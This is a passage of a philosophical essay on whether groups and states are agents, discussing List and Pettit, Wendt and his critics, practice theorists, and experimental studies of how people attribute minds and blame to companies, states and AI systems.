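Suppose a second cabinet also has three ministers. Its defence minister accepts both premises, as before, but her two colleagues think that the neighbour broke the treaty and deny that this would justify a strike. One minister therefore favours the strike and two oppose it, as in the original cabinet. If both cabinets decide by voting on the premises, the original one attacks and the second does not. A rule based only on the ministers' views about the strike could not produce both results, because those views are divided the same way in each cabinet.

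A cabinet's views still depend on its ministers' views. Anyone who knows the ministers' views on all the premises and the procedure for combining them can work out the cabinet's position. Philosophers call this dependence supervenience. The group's attitudes cannot change unless something changes among the members, though different sets of members could produce the same group attitudes. In *Group agency and supervenience* (2010), List and Pettit call the relation "setwise" rather than "proposition-wise" because the group's judgment on one proposition depends on members' judgments across the whole set of propositions.

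They present this as a middle position. Individuals supply everything that goes into a group's view, without any mysterious extra force such as Rousseau's general will. But they argue that a group that must stay coherent over many connected issues cannot just copy its members' views, so it has to develop a mind of its own.

### The individualists' case

The discursive dilemma refutes one form of reductionism, on which "the cabinet believes the strike is justified" means that most ministers believe it. It does not refute a subtler form, on which a reductionist describes the vote on each premise, the rule for combining the votes and the ministers' willingness to abide by it, without attributing a mind to the cabinet.

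Michael Bratman, an American philosopher of action, has worked out much of what such a description would contain. When two people paint a house together, each intends that they paint it, each intends that the other's intention help bring this about, their plans are compatible (they agree on a colour, for example), and all of this is out in the open between them. This requires no mind beyond theirs. The ministers can likewise share an intention to go where the premises lead, which explains why the foreign minister goes along with a strike that she thinks is wrong. In *Shared and Institutional Agency* (2022), Bratman allows that an institution can have intentions, but he denies that it must therefore be a subject with a dense web of beliefs and desires like a person's.

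Kirk Ludwig, another American philosopher, starts from the grammar of sentences about groups. On his account, "the ministers drafted the order" means that each of them contributed to the drafting and nobody else did, so it requires no agent besides the ministers. *From Plural to Institutional Agency* (2017) extends this analysis to organisations through the roles people hold in them. A spokeswoman's announcement counts as the government's because the people concerned accept a rule that gives her that function, and individuals do all the accepting and announcing. Waltz and Gilpin did without an account of this kind. It handles Maitland's puzzle about a country's debts better than a list of officials would, because roles outlast the people who fill them.

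Sylvan (2012) argues in *How to Be a Redundant Realist* that List and Pettit draw an invalid inference. They observe that group agents must often believe what few of their members believe, and that a group's belief on one matter often depends on its members' attitudes to other matters. They infer that truths about groups are not readily reducible to truths about individuals and that nobody could predict the former from the latter. The two cabinets support Sylvan's objection, since an observer who knew how the ministers voted on the premises could have predicted both decisions. Group agents might still be real but redundant.

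List and Pettit's best reply is that real organisations are more complex than a three-person group. Different officials settle different premises in different years, under procedures that mix votes, precedents and individuals' final say, and no one has a complete record of who believed what. An analyst who wants to know whether a ministry will honour a commitment therefore does better to ask what the ministry has committed itself to than to reconstruct its members' beliefs. This is right, but it rests the case for group agents on the limits of our information, and an individualist can accept it without giving up much.

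The individualists' work may also help List and Pettit with a problem. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, asks how a set of people can become an agent by undertaking to reason as a group, since only an agent seems able to do that. Hobbes's state faced a similar difficulty, because it could not rely on an existing government to authorise its representative. If Bratman is right, the ministers can jointly adopt a procedure before the cabinet has a mind, which would mostly solve the problem.

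### Spiegel's objections

Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, rejects the idea of group agents. She prefers the psychologist Michael Tomasello's account of how human cooperation evolved, first in small hunting parties and much later in large groups whose members followed shared norms without knowing one another. On this account, individuals synchronise their intentions, and a full description of how they do this leaves no separate group agent to describe.

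She objects that the convenience of talking about groups is no evidence that group agents exist. She compares such talk to the laws of thermodynamics, which are simpler than a description of every particle in a gas but can be derived from statistical mechanics. The comparison supports her less than she supposes, because physicists who explain a gas's temperature by the motion of its molecules do not conclude that the gas has no temperature. Group agents could likewise reduce to individuals and still exist, as Sylvan's redundant realist would say.

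Spiegel also denies that the impossibility results reveal an autonomous group mind. She argues that when majority voting gives an inconsistent answer, we could equally conclude that the people have failed to form a group, or relax the conditions until they reach a result they can assent to. List and Pettit can agree about relaxing the conditions, since their 2002 paper mostly describes ways to do so. And the foreign minister assents to being bound by the cabinet's policy to strike while still believing that the strike is unjustified, so the policy cannot consist of her own belief.

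Spiegel's criticism of the comparison with the brain is stronger. List and Pettit say that a group's mind depends on its members roughly as a person's mind depends on neurons. Spiegel replies that we have other grounds for believing that people have minds, so we can look to neurons to explain them, whereas the existence of group minds is the point in dispute. She is right that supervenience cannot establish that group minds exist. The average age of the cabinet supervenes on the ministers' ages, and nobody takes it for an agent. List and Pettit must therefore rely on their definition, under which anything that represents, wants and acts in the right way is an agent, whether it is a person, a robot or a cabinet. Readers who think that real belief requires more than this will reject both the cabinet and the robot as agents.

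Her remaining objection is that fining companies does not prove they are agents. When American regulators fined Facebook about five billion dollars over privacy violations, she argues, the cost could fall on employees who had known nothing about the violations.

### Real group agents and apparent ones

Even if some groups are agents, many things we describe as agents are not. In *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions* (2014), Pettit distinguishes three ways to doubt a group's agency. A group agent would be an expressive fiction if talk of its agency were only metaphor, a pragmatic fiction if the agency belonged to an individual or set of individuals, and a theoretical fiction if social science could do without it. Pettit rejects all three as accounts of group agents in general, but each fits some cases.

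When journalists write that the bond market is nervous about a government's budget, they are using a metaphor. Traders sell for their own separate reasons, and if the market's behaviour on Monday conflicts with its behaviour on Friday, nobody has the job of reconciling the two. A despotism is a less obvious case. If a ruler decides every question alone and his officials obey, his state will be as coherent as he is, and it will satisfy universal domain and systematicity by giving up anonymity completely. But its view on every matter is simply the ruler's, and an analyst who understood him would learn nothing more by studying the state. Pettit's description of a pragmatic fiction fits such a state well.

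The strongest candidates for groups that hold a view their members do not are those whose procedures can bind them to a position their present members would not choose. For example, a government may keep a treaty most of its ministers dislike because courts, earlier undertakings and its own stated principles require it. Pettit (2023) counts the states that rule societies and represent them internationally as group agents, and distinguishes five elements of group agency: flexibility in pursuing purposes, the acquiescence of individuals, authorising a voice to speak for the group, constructing that voice, and a capacity for commitment. Hobbes explained how people could authorise a voice, but he thought the voice already existed, in a monarch or in a majority. The discursive dilemma shows why an assembly has to construct one.

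Acquiescence matters because the argument about the cabinet shows, at most, that the cabinet is an agent, and the citizens did not vote on the treaty or on what would justify a strike. Lewis-Martin (2022), in *What kinds of groups are group agents?*, observes that philosophers still disagree about which kind of group can be an agent, and asks what makes a group a distinct individual. For a state, the answer could be the cabinet, the whole apparatus of government, or everyone who goes along with what officials do in the country's name. When we say that Australia wanted global standards for AI, we might mean a few ministers or nearly everyone who lives there.

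## Wendt's argument that states really have intentions

Whereas List and Pettit start from the votes inside a committee, Wendt had started a few years earlier from what an observer outside a state can predict. In *Social Theory of International Politics*, Wendt (1999) wrote that "states are people too". He argued that relations between states depend on the ideas they share, and that states can come to treat one another as enemies, rivals or friends. His theory needed states that really hold views and aims, because a fiction cannot come to see an old enemy as a friend.

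### Germany on 21 June 1941

Wendt's example is the German invasion of the Soviet Union. An observer who, on 21 June 1941, attributed to the German state an intention to invade the next day would have correctly predicted what millions of people were about to do. Wendt thinks it would have been difficult or even impossible to make sense of events without that idea. He asks those who call state agency a useful fiction to explain why it is so useful that we can hardly do without it.

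Wendt takes his own explanation from the philosophy of science. Nobody can see a quark, but physicists who assume that quarks exist predict the results of experiments very well. Scientific realists infer that quarks do exist, because otherwise this success would be a miracle. Wendt similarly infers that the state is a structure capable of intentional action, because this best explains the behaviour we observe. His argument therefore depends on whether a rival explanation could account for the success of predictions that assume states have intentions.

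An assumption sometimes works for reasons other than being true. Astronomers who treat a planet's mass as if it were all at the centre get the right orbit because a round body pulls on others almost exactly as a point of the same mass would.

The international relations theorist Hidemi Suganami offers an explanation of this kind for states in *On Wendt's philosophy* (2002). He holds that talk of a state's intentions is a fiction, but a useful one whenever the state is effective. A state is effective to the extent that individuals treat it as an important part of the world they live in. Germany in June 1941 was about as effective as a state can be. Anyone who knew that Hitler had decided to invade the Soviet Union and that his army was carrying out the decision could have predicted the invasion.

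Suganami also points out that Wendt conflates whether a state exists with whether it has intentions. Wendt imagines an American called John who refuses to pay his taxes because the United States is only a fiction, and who then suffers consequences as real as a stubbed toe. For Suganami, this makes John a fool, since a prudent person who thought the state's intentions fictitious would still pay. Suganami accepts that states exist, as the English language and the United Nations do, because people keep acting on a shared belief in them. He is right about John, because something can have real effects without having intentions, as the English language does for anyone who tries to get by in London without it.

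A dictatorship is a weak example for Wendt's purposes because it is the kind of state that best fits Pettit's description of a pragmatic fiction. The Panama Canal would have served him better. In 1977 Jimmy Carter signed treaties promising to give Panama control of the canal at the end of 1999. Ronald Reagan had campaigned against giving it up, but as president he left the treaties in force, and the United States handed over the canal on schedule under Bill Clinton. A forecaster in 1981 would have predicted this correctly by relying on the American commitment, but could easily have got it wrong by relying on Reagan's known opinions. Suganami could reply that each president had his own reasons for respecting the treaties. But many of those reasons would concern what the United States had already promised, so the explanation would still refer to the state.

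The comparison with physics also overstates how well international relations theories predict events. Scholars who treated states as rational persons did not expect the Soviet Union to give up control of Eastern Europe in 1989, and no theory in the field predicts anything as exactly as particle physics does. Wendt's best evidence is instead the success of ordinary expectations about armies, tax offices and treaties.

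In 2004 Wendt added that if state personhood were only a fiction, scholars would probably have replaced it by now with a more precise concept. A less flattering explanation for why they have kept it is that their discipline needs the state as an agent. Wight thinks this need partly explains why international relations scholars have never examined agency systematically.

Wendt also appeals to the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose intentional stance is a method of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires. According to Dennett, anything whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and in abundance is an intentional system. Unlike the argument about quarks, in which a physicist infers a hidden cause and can be wrong about it, Dennett's view requires only predictability. If Wendt relies on Dennett, Suganami's rival explanation does little to weaken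 his argument, since Germany would be an intentional system however it came to be effective. But even a thermostat passes Dennett's test in a minimal way, so prediction alone cannot show that a state has the higher grade of purposiveness that Wendt requires of a person.

### Five objections to reductionism

Wendt reserves corporate intentions for groups with a central authority that can bind their members, which include states, multinational companies and most campaigning organisations. He regards the European Union as a mixed case, less capable of agency because it has institutions but a decentralised structure. People have collective intentions whenever they do something together. In this sense even enemies at war cooperate, because the war ends if one side refuses to fight, but nobody thinks the two armies form a single agent. A poetry reading group comes closer, since its members see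 themselves as a group with a shared goal, although nobody can give them orders. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert calls such groups plural subjects.

All sides agree that a group's intentions depend on individuals. Wendt treats Bratman as the most sophisticated reductionist. On Wendt's account, reductionism requires that some or all members personally share the group's intention and that this is common knowledge, meaning that each believes the others share it, believes that the others believe this, and so on. For Australia, this would mean that people share an idea of the country as an actor with certain interests and know that others share it. Wendt draws five objections to this view from the philosophical literature.

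One argument against reducing a state's intentions to those of its citizens is that the reduction is circular. A reductionist who traces Australia's wants to its citizens has already mentioned Australia, because a citizen is a member of a state. Maitland raised a similar problem for anyone trying to say who owes a country's debts. The objection defeats attempts to describe people without their institutions, but reductionists can answer it with Ludwig's analysis of roles, which lets them define a citizen by rules that people accept, without assuming that the state has a mind. Even if the circularity were unavoidable, it would do little to show that states have intentions, since we cannot explain what a spouse is without mentioning marriage, and marriages have no intentions.

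Groups can also intend things that none of their members intend. The discursive dilemma can produce such cases, but Wendt mentions more ordinary ones, in which people take part in a policy to avoid a quarrel, because someone coerces them, or out of solidarity. These cases refute reductionism if it requires members to share the group's intention. Of the five objections, this one is the most damaging to the version of reductionism that Wendt describes. It is weaker against the subtler version, which requires only that members be willing to go along.

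Wendt's next objection concerns replacement. He suggests that the American intention to invade Iraq depended relatively little on which Americans held it, much as different brain states can realise the same mental state. He adds that a state can remain the same state after all its members have died and been replaced. Complete turnover is weak evidence of a mind, since a queue outside a bakery can last all morning although nobody who stood in it at eight is still there at noon. The claim about Iraq is more interesting, but its truth depends on which Americans are replaced. The invasion would have gone ahead with a different thousand soldiers or clerks, but it is much less certain that it would have with a different president, and scholars still disagree about what Al Gore would have done.

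Wendt considers it "arguably decisive" that groups do things no individual can do, such as waging war or imposing sanctions. This argument looks weaker than he thinks. Nobody can play a string quartet alone, but a quartet seems to need only four players who each intend to play their part with the others. His argument has more force for acts that require a legal status. A country's inhabitants could not ratify a treaty even if they all acted together. But that is because they lack authority under the rules for making treaties, and a reductionist can explain those rules in the same way as citizenship.

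The remaining objection is that we can intend only what we can control. I can intend to vote, but hardly to win the election, and no individual controls what a group does. The objection applies directly to Bratman's example of house painters who each intend that they paint the house together. Bratman has replied that someone can intend an outcome that depends on other people if she can reliably predict that they will do their part in response. A president who signs a sanctions order is in this position because she can count on customs officers to enforce it, but a single customs officer is not. So the objection succeeds for most of a state's members but fails for the few at the top, and a reductionist can accept that result and look for the state's intentions among those few.

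Wendt reports that many philosophers have concluded from these problems that reducing group intentions to those of individuals is "often impossible in practice", even if it is desirable in theory. As-if theorists can accept this, because they never committed to spelling out the reduction.

### Supervenience and the border province

Many scholars assume physicalism, the view that everything is ultimately physical. Because a state has no brain, they suspect that it could have real intentions only if it had some additional, non-physical substance. Wendt answers that physicalism does not require reductionism, and he describes two ways of combining it with real group intentions.

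The weaker way is supervenience, the relation that List and Pettit find between a cabinet's views and its ministers'. Suppose two countries are each at war to take a border province. Both states can have this war aim even if conscripts in one want the province and conscripts in the other fight only because deserters go to prison. But if the members of both states have identical intentions, from the president down to the conscripts, the two states' intentions must be identical too. The members' intentions make up the war aim rather than cause it.

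The same opinions in a cabinet can lead to peace or war depending on the voting procedure. The formula is therefore false unless the members' intentions include an intention to follow a particular procedure.

Wendt finds supervenience in the work of Gilbert and of John Searle, an American philosopher of mind. Gilbert thinks that members of a group need not personally have its intentions, as long as they are jointly committed to them. This means that they accept an obligation to act on the intentions, others may hold them to it, and nobody may withdraw unilaterally. In this sense, a conscript can act on a war aim even if he thinks the war is a mistake. Searle explains cooperation by a sense of other people as possible partners, a capacity he considers more basic than any intention.

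Neither Gilbert nor Searle fully supports Wendt's argument. Gilbert considers groups plural subjects partly because individuals act on behalf of a group's intentions, while parts of a brain do not act on behalf of a person's. Searle holds that "we intend" cannot be broken down into a set of "I intend" statements, but he locates the thought entirely in individual heads and sees no need for a group mind. On his account, an intention can be irreducibly collective in form without belonging to a collective. Annette Baier thought Searle's theory only superficially different from Bratman's.

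Supervenience shows how a state could have intentions in a physical world without a brain of its own, which removes an objection to realism about state persons. Wendt says that supervenience alone justifies this realism, but it gives no reason to think that any state actually has intentions, so the positive case still rests on the miracle argument and the failure of reductionism.

### Emergence and knowing how to fight a war

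The stronger way is emergence, in which a group's intentions are more independent and help shape those of its members. It is supported partly by externalism, the view that what a person thinks depends partly on her surroundings. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Tyler Burge, a man believes he has arthritis in his thigh. He is mistaken, because arthritis affects only joints. If he had grown up in a community that also used the word for ailments like his, the same events in his body and brain would have amounted to a different, true belief. A soldier's intention to surrender likewise depends on a practice of surrendering that he did not invent.

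If externalism is right, individuals are not self-sufficient units from which we can construct the state. Wendt concedes that this does not show that groups think, so he turns to research on collective cognition, which treats thinking as computation and finds cases in which several people carry out a computation together. Edwin Hutchins explained navigation aboard an American naval ship in this way. The sociologist Karin Knorr-Cetina studied physics experiments involving hundreds of people, in which nobody was in charge and nobody knew all the procedures, and concluded that the experiment itself had replaced the individual as the knower.

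Wendt's equivalent example for states is war. Some people plan supply routes, others fly aircraft or decode messages, and no one knows everything about all these tasks, yet states know how to wage war. If a mind is whatever carries out the right computations, and if having intentions is enough for having a mind, as the philosopher Deborah Tollefsen argues, then a state that has intentions also has a mind.

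But knowledge can be spread out in this way even where there is no agent. In 1958 the American writer Leonard Read pointed out that nobody knows how to make a pencil from scratch, which would require felling the cedar, mining the graphite and refining the metal for the tip. People still make pencils, through thousands of separate purchases, and few would say the pencil trade has a mind. Wendt could reply that an army has a central command and a market does not. In that case the central command makes the state an agent, and the fact that nobody knows the whole task adds little to his argument.

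Wendt relied on supervenience in 1999. By 2004 he thought emergence was the better approach, but he didn't defend it because he needed only the weaker option. He also acknowledged that physicalism and emergence might be incompatible.

### Machines

Wendt calls intentionality "substrate neutral", meaning that it does not depend on what a system is made of. The beliefs and desires in the rational actor model are functional states, defined by what they do, and he compares them to programs. He remarks, without argument, that machines are unlikely ever to feel anything. On physicalist assumptions, he places the same limit on states, allowing them intentions but not experience.

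Wendt therefore has no ground for denying intentions to a machine merely because it is a machine. The argument from collective cognition makes denial even harder, because it rests on the view that the mind is essentially a computer. Someone who accepts on that basis that a defence ministry thinks can hardly refuse on principle to accept that a computer does.

### Who does the thinking

*Social Theory of International Politics* prompted enough disagreement over the idea of states as persons that Patrick Jackson organised a forum on the subject in the *Review of International Studies* in 2004. Jackson and Iver Neumann objected to Wendt's interest in the inner make-up of states. Wight also objected, although he shared Wendt's scientific realism. By Wendt's account, Wight made a compelling case that states cannot be reduced to their members, but held that the intentions of states can be.

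Wight's position fits the evidence rather well. The state's legal powers, its offices and its survival through complete turnover of its members all suggest that it is more than a collection of people, but not that it wants anything. On Wight's view, an American president can order sanctions only because the office exists, but the intention behind the order belongs to the president and his advisers. Wendt replies mainly with the five objections. The hardest for Wight to answer is the one about intentions that no member holds. When a coalition government adopts a compromise that every minister dislikes, Wight has to say whose intention the compromise reflects. He could answer that each minister intends to uphold it, though none of them would have chosen it.

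John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato, two theorists of power politics, later studied how such decisions come about. In *How States Think* (2023), they argue that a state's rationality lies in its leaders' deliberation. They consider an individual policymaker rational if she relies on a credible theory of how the world works, meaning one that is logically sound and supported by evidence. A state is rational if its leading policymakers debate their views openly and settle on a policy based on a credible theory, with a final decider choosing if they cannot agree. A decision can be rational even if its outcome is disastrous. They count the German decision to invade the Soviet Union as rational and the American decision to invade Iraq as non-rational.

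Wendt used both invasions as examples of state intention, and they look alike from outside, since in each a government gives an order and an army crosses a border. To tell them apart, Mearsheimer and Rosato had to examine what particular people said to one another beforehand. Their classification is open to dispute, especially for Germany, where generals who contradicted Hitler risked their careers. But if rationality depends on deliberation, correctly predicting an invasion does not show whether the state was rational. Despite the book's title, a few policymakers do the thinking in their account. Because debate takes more than one person, the rationality they describe belongs to a group, but that group is far smaller than Germany or the United States.

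Lomas (2005), in *Anthropomorphism, personification and ethics*, objected that Wendt's thin version of personhood neglects normative criteria and is false to the full nature of human beings. He also doubted that any state is ever the perfect corporate agent Wendt describes, and thought such a state would be suspect, presumably because a country with a single will must have suppressed its dissenters. Wendt (2005), in *How not to argue against state personhood*, replied that Lomas had not engaged with his central points, and that whether states are persons matters for explaining patterns such as states balancing against one another's power.

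Wendt is right that how unattractive a perfectly unified state would be is no evidence about real states. His argument does not require perfect unity, since people are imperfect agents too. But Lomas had reason to worry about the moral side. In 2004 Wendt had briefly defended states as persons on moral grounds, suggesting that they bring order and some justice to the world, and that they are easier to hold politically accountable as persons than as something more amorphous. He also admitted that state persons are real only as long as individuals accept them and take part in them, and that scholars who write about states as persons help keep them in existence.

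## States as products of recognition and everyday speech

Several other international relations scholars think Wendt's concession that state persons need acceptance covers nearly everything there is to know about them. In their view, people make a state an actor by speaking in its name, answering it and telling its history. They find nothing further inside the state that acts, only more people doing the same.

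### A self made of stories

Ringmar's *On the Ontological Status of the State* (1996) compares the question of what a state is with the question of what a self is. Nobody can point to a self, so people explain who they are by describing what they are like and telling a story about their past and future. For Ringmar, a state's identity is likewise a story that people tell about a "we" with a past and a future. The story has to come before the national interest, because nothing can be in Sweden's interest until Sweden exists. Other people can refuse to believe the story, so its tellers need an audience that accepts it.

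In a book of the same year, Ringmar used this idea to explain why Sweden entered the Thirty Years War in 1630. Historians had usually cited security or Baltic trade, but he argued that Sweden's leaders fought to make others recognise their country as the great power they believed it to be. In 1629 the Holy Roman Emperor's side had refused to admit Swedish envoys to peace talks at Lübeck, and the Swedish war manifesto listed this among its grievances. The manifesto is weak evidence for Ringmar's argument, because governments write manifestos to justify wars, and a king who wanted only Baltic ports would also have had reason to publish the insult.

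Sweden's leaders wanted something that legal recognition could not give them. Sending and Holm, in *States before relations*, find the same difference in the modern system, where a state becomes sovereign in law through a one-off recognition but continues to seek social and political recognition, often in frustration. A country can hold a seat at the United Nations for decades while its ministers still feel that nobody sees it as they describe it. Other scholars have since studied the stories themselves. Felix Berenskoetter's *Parameters of a National Biography* treats the nation as a community that forms around a biographical narrative and is a product of political processes.

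Wendt also drew on this literature. He calls states purposive actors with a sense of self, and Neumann (2004), in *Beware of organicism*, traces Wendt's account of that self as a narrative structure to the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur and to Ringmar. Neumann's title warns against thinking of the state as a living body. According to Franke and Roos (2010), in *Actor, structure, process*, Neumann places Wendt in the tradition of Émile Durkheim, the French sociologist who treated society as a reality over and above its members, and stresses that states can divide, merge, interlock and specialise.

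Recent history supports his view. East Germany joined West Germany in 1990 and Czechoslovakia split into two countries in 1993, whereas bodies rarely merge or divide. Czech and Slovak politicians had been telling different stories about the state they shared, and a scholar who pictured Czechoslovakia as an organism would have had trouble seeing that they disagreed about its boundaries.

### People are states too

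Patrick Jackson went further than Neumann. Wendt had written that states are people too, and Jackson's article for the 2004 forum reversed the slogan to say that people are states too. He revived "personation", Hobbes's word for acting in another's name. Wendt describes personation in Jackson's sense as the set of practices through which something becomes an actor with certain properties.

Suppose an ambassador delivers a note in the name of France. The receiving ministry files it as a French protest, newspapers report that France has protested, and the next French government refers back to it. By then France has protested, and nobody needs to identify a further event inside France as the real protest.

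In MacKay and Levin's summary, Jackson argues that people are socially constructed actors as much as states are. Suppose a woman signs a letter giving up a claim to a house. If she signs as herself, she loses the claim. If she signs as executor of her father's will, his estate loses it, and if she signs as a bank's lawyer, the bank does. Her hand moves the same way each time, but which actor gives up the claim depends on practices of signing and representation that other people maintain.

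In a 1999 article, Jackson and the American political scientist Daniel Nexon proposed that scholars start with relations rather than states and ask how patterns of interaction produce what look like stable actors. Most theories take the actors as given and ask how they interact. Jackson and Nexon also expect "agency" to turn out to be several abilities, not all of which every agent has.

Braun, Schindler and Wille (2018), in *Rethinking agency in International Relations*, turn this into a research programme. They define agency as the capacity to act, and criticise scholars for deciding who has it before looking at any evidence. In their view, agency is a "practical achievement" that people gain, contest and lose, and these struggles matter because agency brings moral responsibility, legal obligation and the right to represent others. They draw on the British philosopher J. L. Austin, who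 pointed out that someone who says "I apologise" is making an apology, not describing one. Jacques Derrida added that such an utterance can always fail.

Kosovo's assembly declared independence in February 2008, and the United States recognised the new state the next day. Catalonia's parliament declared independence in October 2017, but no government recognised it, and Madrid took over the regional administration within hours. The declarations were much the same kind of speech, but the response of other governments made a great difference to what they achieved. However, Serbian forces had left Kosovo in 1999, while Spanish police had never left Catalonia. A defender of Wendt would say that Kosovo already had some of the internal features of a state, and that foreign governments were partly responding to them.

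### Can a pig be a defendant?

Wendt argues against Jackson that persons cannot be social "all the way down", and he cites the medieval animal trials as evidence. He says a psychological person organises itself in a way that its social setting cannot explain.

A practice theorist can answer by pointing to what the court did. According to a much-repeated story, the French lawyer Bartholomew Chassenée defended the rats of Autun in the early sixteenth century, arguing that they had failed to appear because the town's cats made the journey unsafe. The rats had an advocate, as Hobbes's bridge has an overseer. The practice gave them representation in court and nothing else, since no rat ever did anything as a defendant. The practices that make France an actor extend much further, because people draft diplomatic notes, raise taxes and train soldiers as officials of France.

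This answer also makes Wendt's line between inside and outside harder to draw. A pig has a skin, and we can ask what happens inside it whatever the judges think, but the inside of a state consists of offices, voting rules and chains of command, which are themselves conventions that people maintain. A practice theorist can agree with Wendt that Taiwan has the make-up of a state without recognition by other states, and add that the Taiwanese themselves recognise it. For states, then, the two positions differ mainly over whether to call those conventions the state's inner constitution or another layer of social practice.

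The answer doesn't solve the problem with the claim about human beings. Practices determine whether a signature binds a woman or a bank, but a newborn baby is hungry before anyone treats it as an actor. Jackson's later position seems to me to change the form of this problem without solving it.

According to Duck of Minerva's *Conscious States in a World of Make Believe*, he argued in a later symposium that a concept of moral personhood, rather than a list of observed criteria, should guide scholars and policymakers. On that view, the medieval judges' mistake was to adopt a practice that nobody should adopt, not to misobserve the pig. But if asked why nobody should adopt it, most people would say that the pig could not understand what was happening, which is a fact about the pig.

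### Rules that only people can follow

Ulrich Franke and Ulrich Roos agree that a state consists of practice but deny that it is an actor. They object that Wendt left his readers only two choices, to reduce states to individuals or to accept them as real persons. They propose a third, in which states are "structures of corporate practice" and only human beings act.

Such a structure begins with a problem that no one can solve alone. People agree on rules for dealing with it, which Franke and Roos sort by what they do. Some define the problem, which for an army is handling violent conflicts with other states in its own state's favour. Others create posts, such as commander-in-chief and deputy, and relate them to one another. The rest set what the holder of each post can and cannot do, so a brigadier has more options than a lance corporal. NATO, al-Qaeda, football teams and families are all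 structures of this kind, but sovereignty is not, because nobody holds a post in it.

People have to apply rules and change them. Drawing on the American pragmatists Charles Sanders Peirce and George Herbert Mead, Franke and Roos argue that an actor needs a body, the ability to see itself as others see it, and the capacity for what Peirce called abduction, which means forming a new hypothesis to explain something unexpected. Abduction matters most in a crisis, when the existing rules don't cover the situation. An army whose rules apply only to wars between states has no routine for fighting a terrorist network, so someone has to think of one. The structure makes some actions possible and others impossible, but it never acts itself. Franke and Roos disagree here with Wight, who credits the state with causal powers.

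Wendt attributes decisions that no member of a group wanted to the group itself, whereas Franke and Roos call them unintended consequences of what individuals did. Franke and Roos's explanation works well for an arms race but less well for a coalition compromise that nobody likes, since the ministers know what they are signing.

The article applies its model to the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme. The analyst lists the structures involved, from Iran and Israel to the International Atomic Energy Agency, asks whether they share a definition of the problem, and then reconstructs the rules that guide people in important posts. For the American side, one such rule was to prevent Iran from obtaining nuclear weapons. The model implies that a new person in the same post may choose differently among the options the post offers. This happened after the article appeared, when Barack Obama's government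 agreed to limits on the programme in 2015 and Donald Trump abandoned the agreement in 2018.

Reagan, by contrast, kept the Panama Canal treaties. The Senate had approved them but never approved the Iran agreement, so the rules of the presidency made it easier for Trump to withdraw. The model is consistent with both cases, so it does little to predict what a president will do. It is more useful for identifying which rules an analyst should look up.

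Franke and Roos also conclude that responsibility for an action always rests with the individual who performed it, while everyone who takes part in a structure shares responsibility for how it distributes power. They reserve responsibility, hope and solidarity for human beings.

Other scholars describe states as persons but limit what this implies. Höne (2014), in *The State-as-Person in International Relations Theory*, considers the state a real social structure that people make sense of by imagining it as a person. She attributes agency to human beings, but thinks the metaphor matters because people who understand the state this way act accordingly and so help to reproduce it. Oprisko and Kaliher (2014), in *The State as a Person*, conclude that a state is a social person but not a biological one.

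### What people do when they personify

Psychologists can test some of practice theorists' claims about how people talk and think, though most of the experiments concern companies. In 2008 the American philosophers Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz asked people to rate sentences about an imaginary firm, Acme Corporation, from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Sentences in which Acme believed, wanted, intended or decided something averaged above 6, while those in which it got depressed or experienced great joy averaged below 4. So English speakers readily attribute purposes to a company but hesitate to attribute feelings to it, which is roughly how Wendt says scholars treat states.

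People's hesitation to say that groups have feelings varies with wording and culture. The philosopher Adam Arico found in 2010 that sentences about a company's feelings sounded better when they said what the feelings were about. In the same year, Bryce Huebner, Michael Bruno and Hagop Sarkissian compared Americans with people in Hong Kong and concluded that the intuition that groups feel nothing is partly cultural.

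"Acme wants to expand" might just be a quick way of talking about Acme's managers, as the as-if view holds. Adrianna Jenkins and colleagues (2014) tested this by asking about groups and their members separately. Participants were sometimes willing to ascribe a mental state to a group while denying it to every individual in it, so they can't always have been using the group's name as shorthand for its members. The researchers also scanned people's brains and found that the regions used to work out what someone else is thinking, including the medial prefrontal cortex and the temporo-parietal junction, were about equally active when people read about individuals and about groups. This is evidence about how readers think, but it shows very little about companies themselves, since readers also work out what fictional characters such as Hamlet are thinking.

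Personifying a group can change how people see the individuals in it. Adam Waytz and Liane Young (2012) found that the more mind participants ascribed to a group, the less they ascribed to its members, and the more they held the group responsible for its collective actions. Someone who sees an army as having a single will may therefore overlook the soldiers who disagree.

Kathleen McGraw and Thomas Dolan (2007) tested whether personifying a state makes people judge it more as they would judge an individual. Earlier research had suggested that people form an impression of an individual as they receive information, but often form an opinion of a group only when asked for one. McGraw and Dolan reported that attitudes to a state were stronger when its leader embodied it. Simone Tang and Kurt Gray (2018) similarly found that a chief executive led people to see a company as capable of feeling,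 which made its apologies more effective and punishing it more satisfying.

These studies explain how attribution works, but they can't establish whether it is correct. Knobe's 2003 experiment shows why. He told 78 people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who approves a programme purely for profit and says he doesn't care how it affects the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82 per cent said he harmed it intentionally, but when it helped, only 23 per cent said he helped it intentionally. The chairman's attitude is the same in both versions. Either something other than his state of mind influenced the answers, or the ordinary idea of intention is not purely about states of mind.

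### Blaming the machine and its makers

Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer (2021) had 513 participants read the same story about a human, a group agent or an AI-driven robot that knowingly risked causing serious harm. Participants judged all three fairly similarly on blame, wrongness and recklessness. When given the option to say that the robot "knew" of the risk only metaphorically, they mostly declined. Oddly, they blamed the robot less when the harm occurred than when it did not, perhaps because they were reluctant to excuse the people behind it.

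In a study published in 2025, Ali Ladak and colleagues had 975 people rate 26 entities, some of them AI systems. Participants thought ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock, and gave AI systems in general less capacity to plan and act than an ant. Yet they held a self-driving Tesla about as responsible for harm as a chimpanzee, so people evidently can blame an entity without thinking it has much of a mind.

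Bertram Malle and colleagues (2025) compared judgments of humans and robots in moral dilemmas, across 13 studies with 7,670 participants. People expected similar conduct from both, but blamed a robot more than a human for refusing to sacrifice one person to save several. In a study of 720 participants, Aikaterina Manoli and colleagues (2025) found that when a chatbot or a human assistant behaved badly, people thought worse of chatbots or human assistants in general. In a second study, with 684 participants, the assistant had a name, and the effect persisted for AI systems but disappeared for humans. Similarly, a foreigner's crime can turn people against his country.

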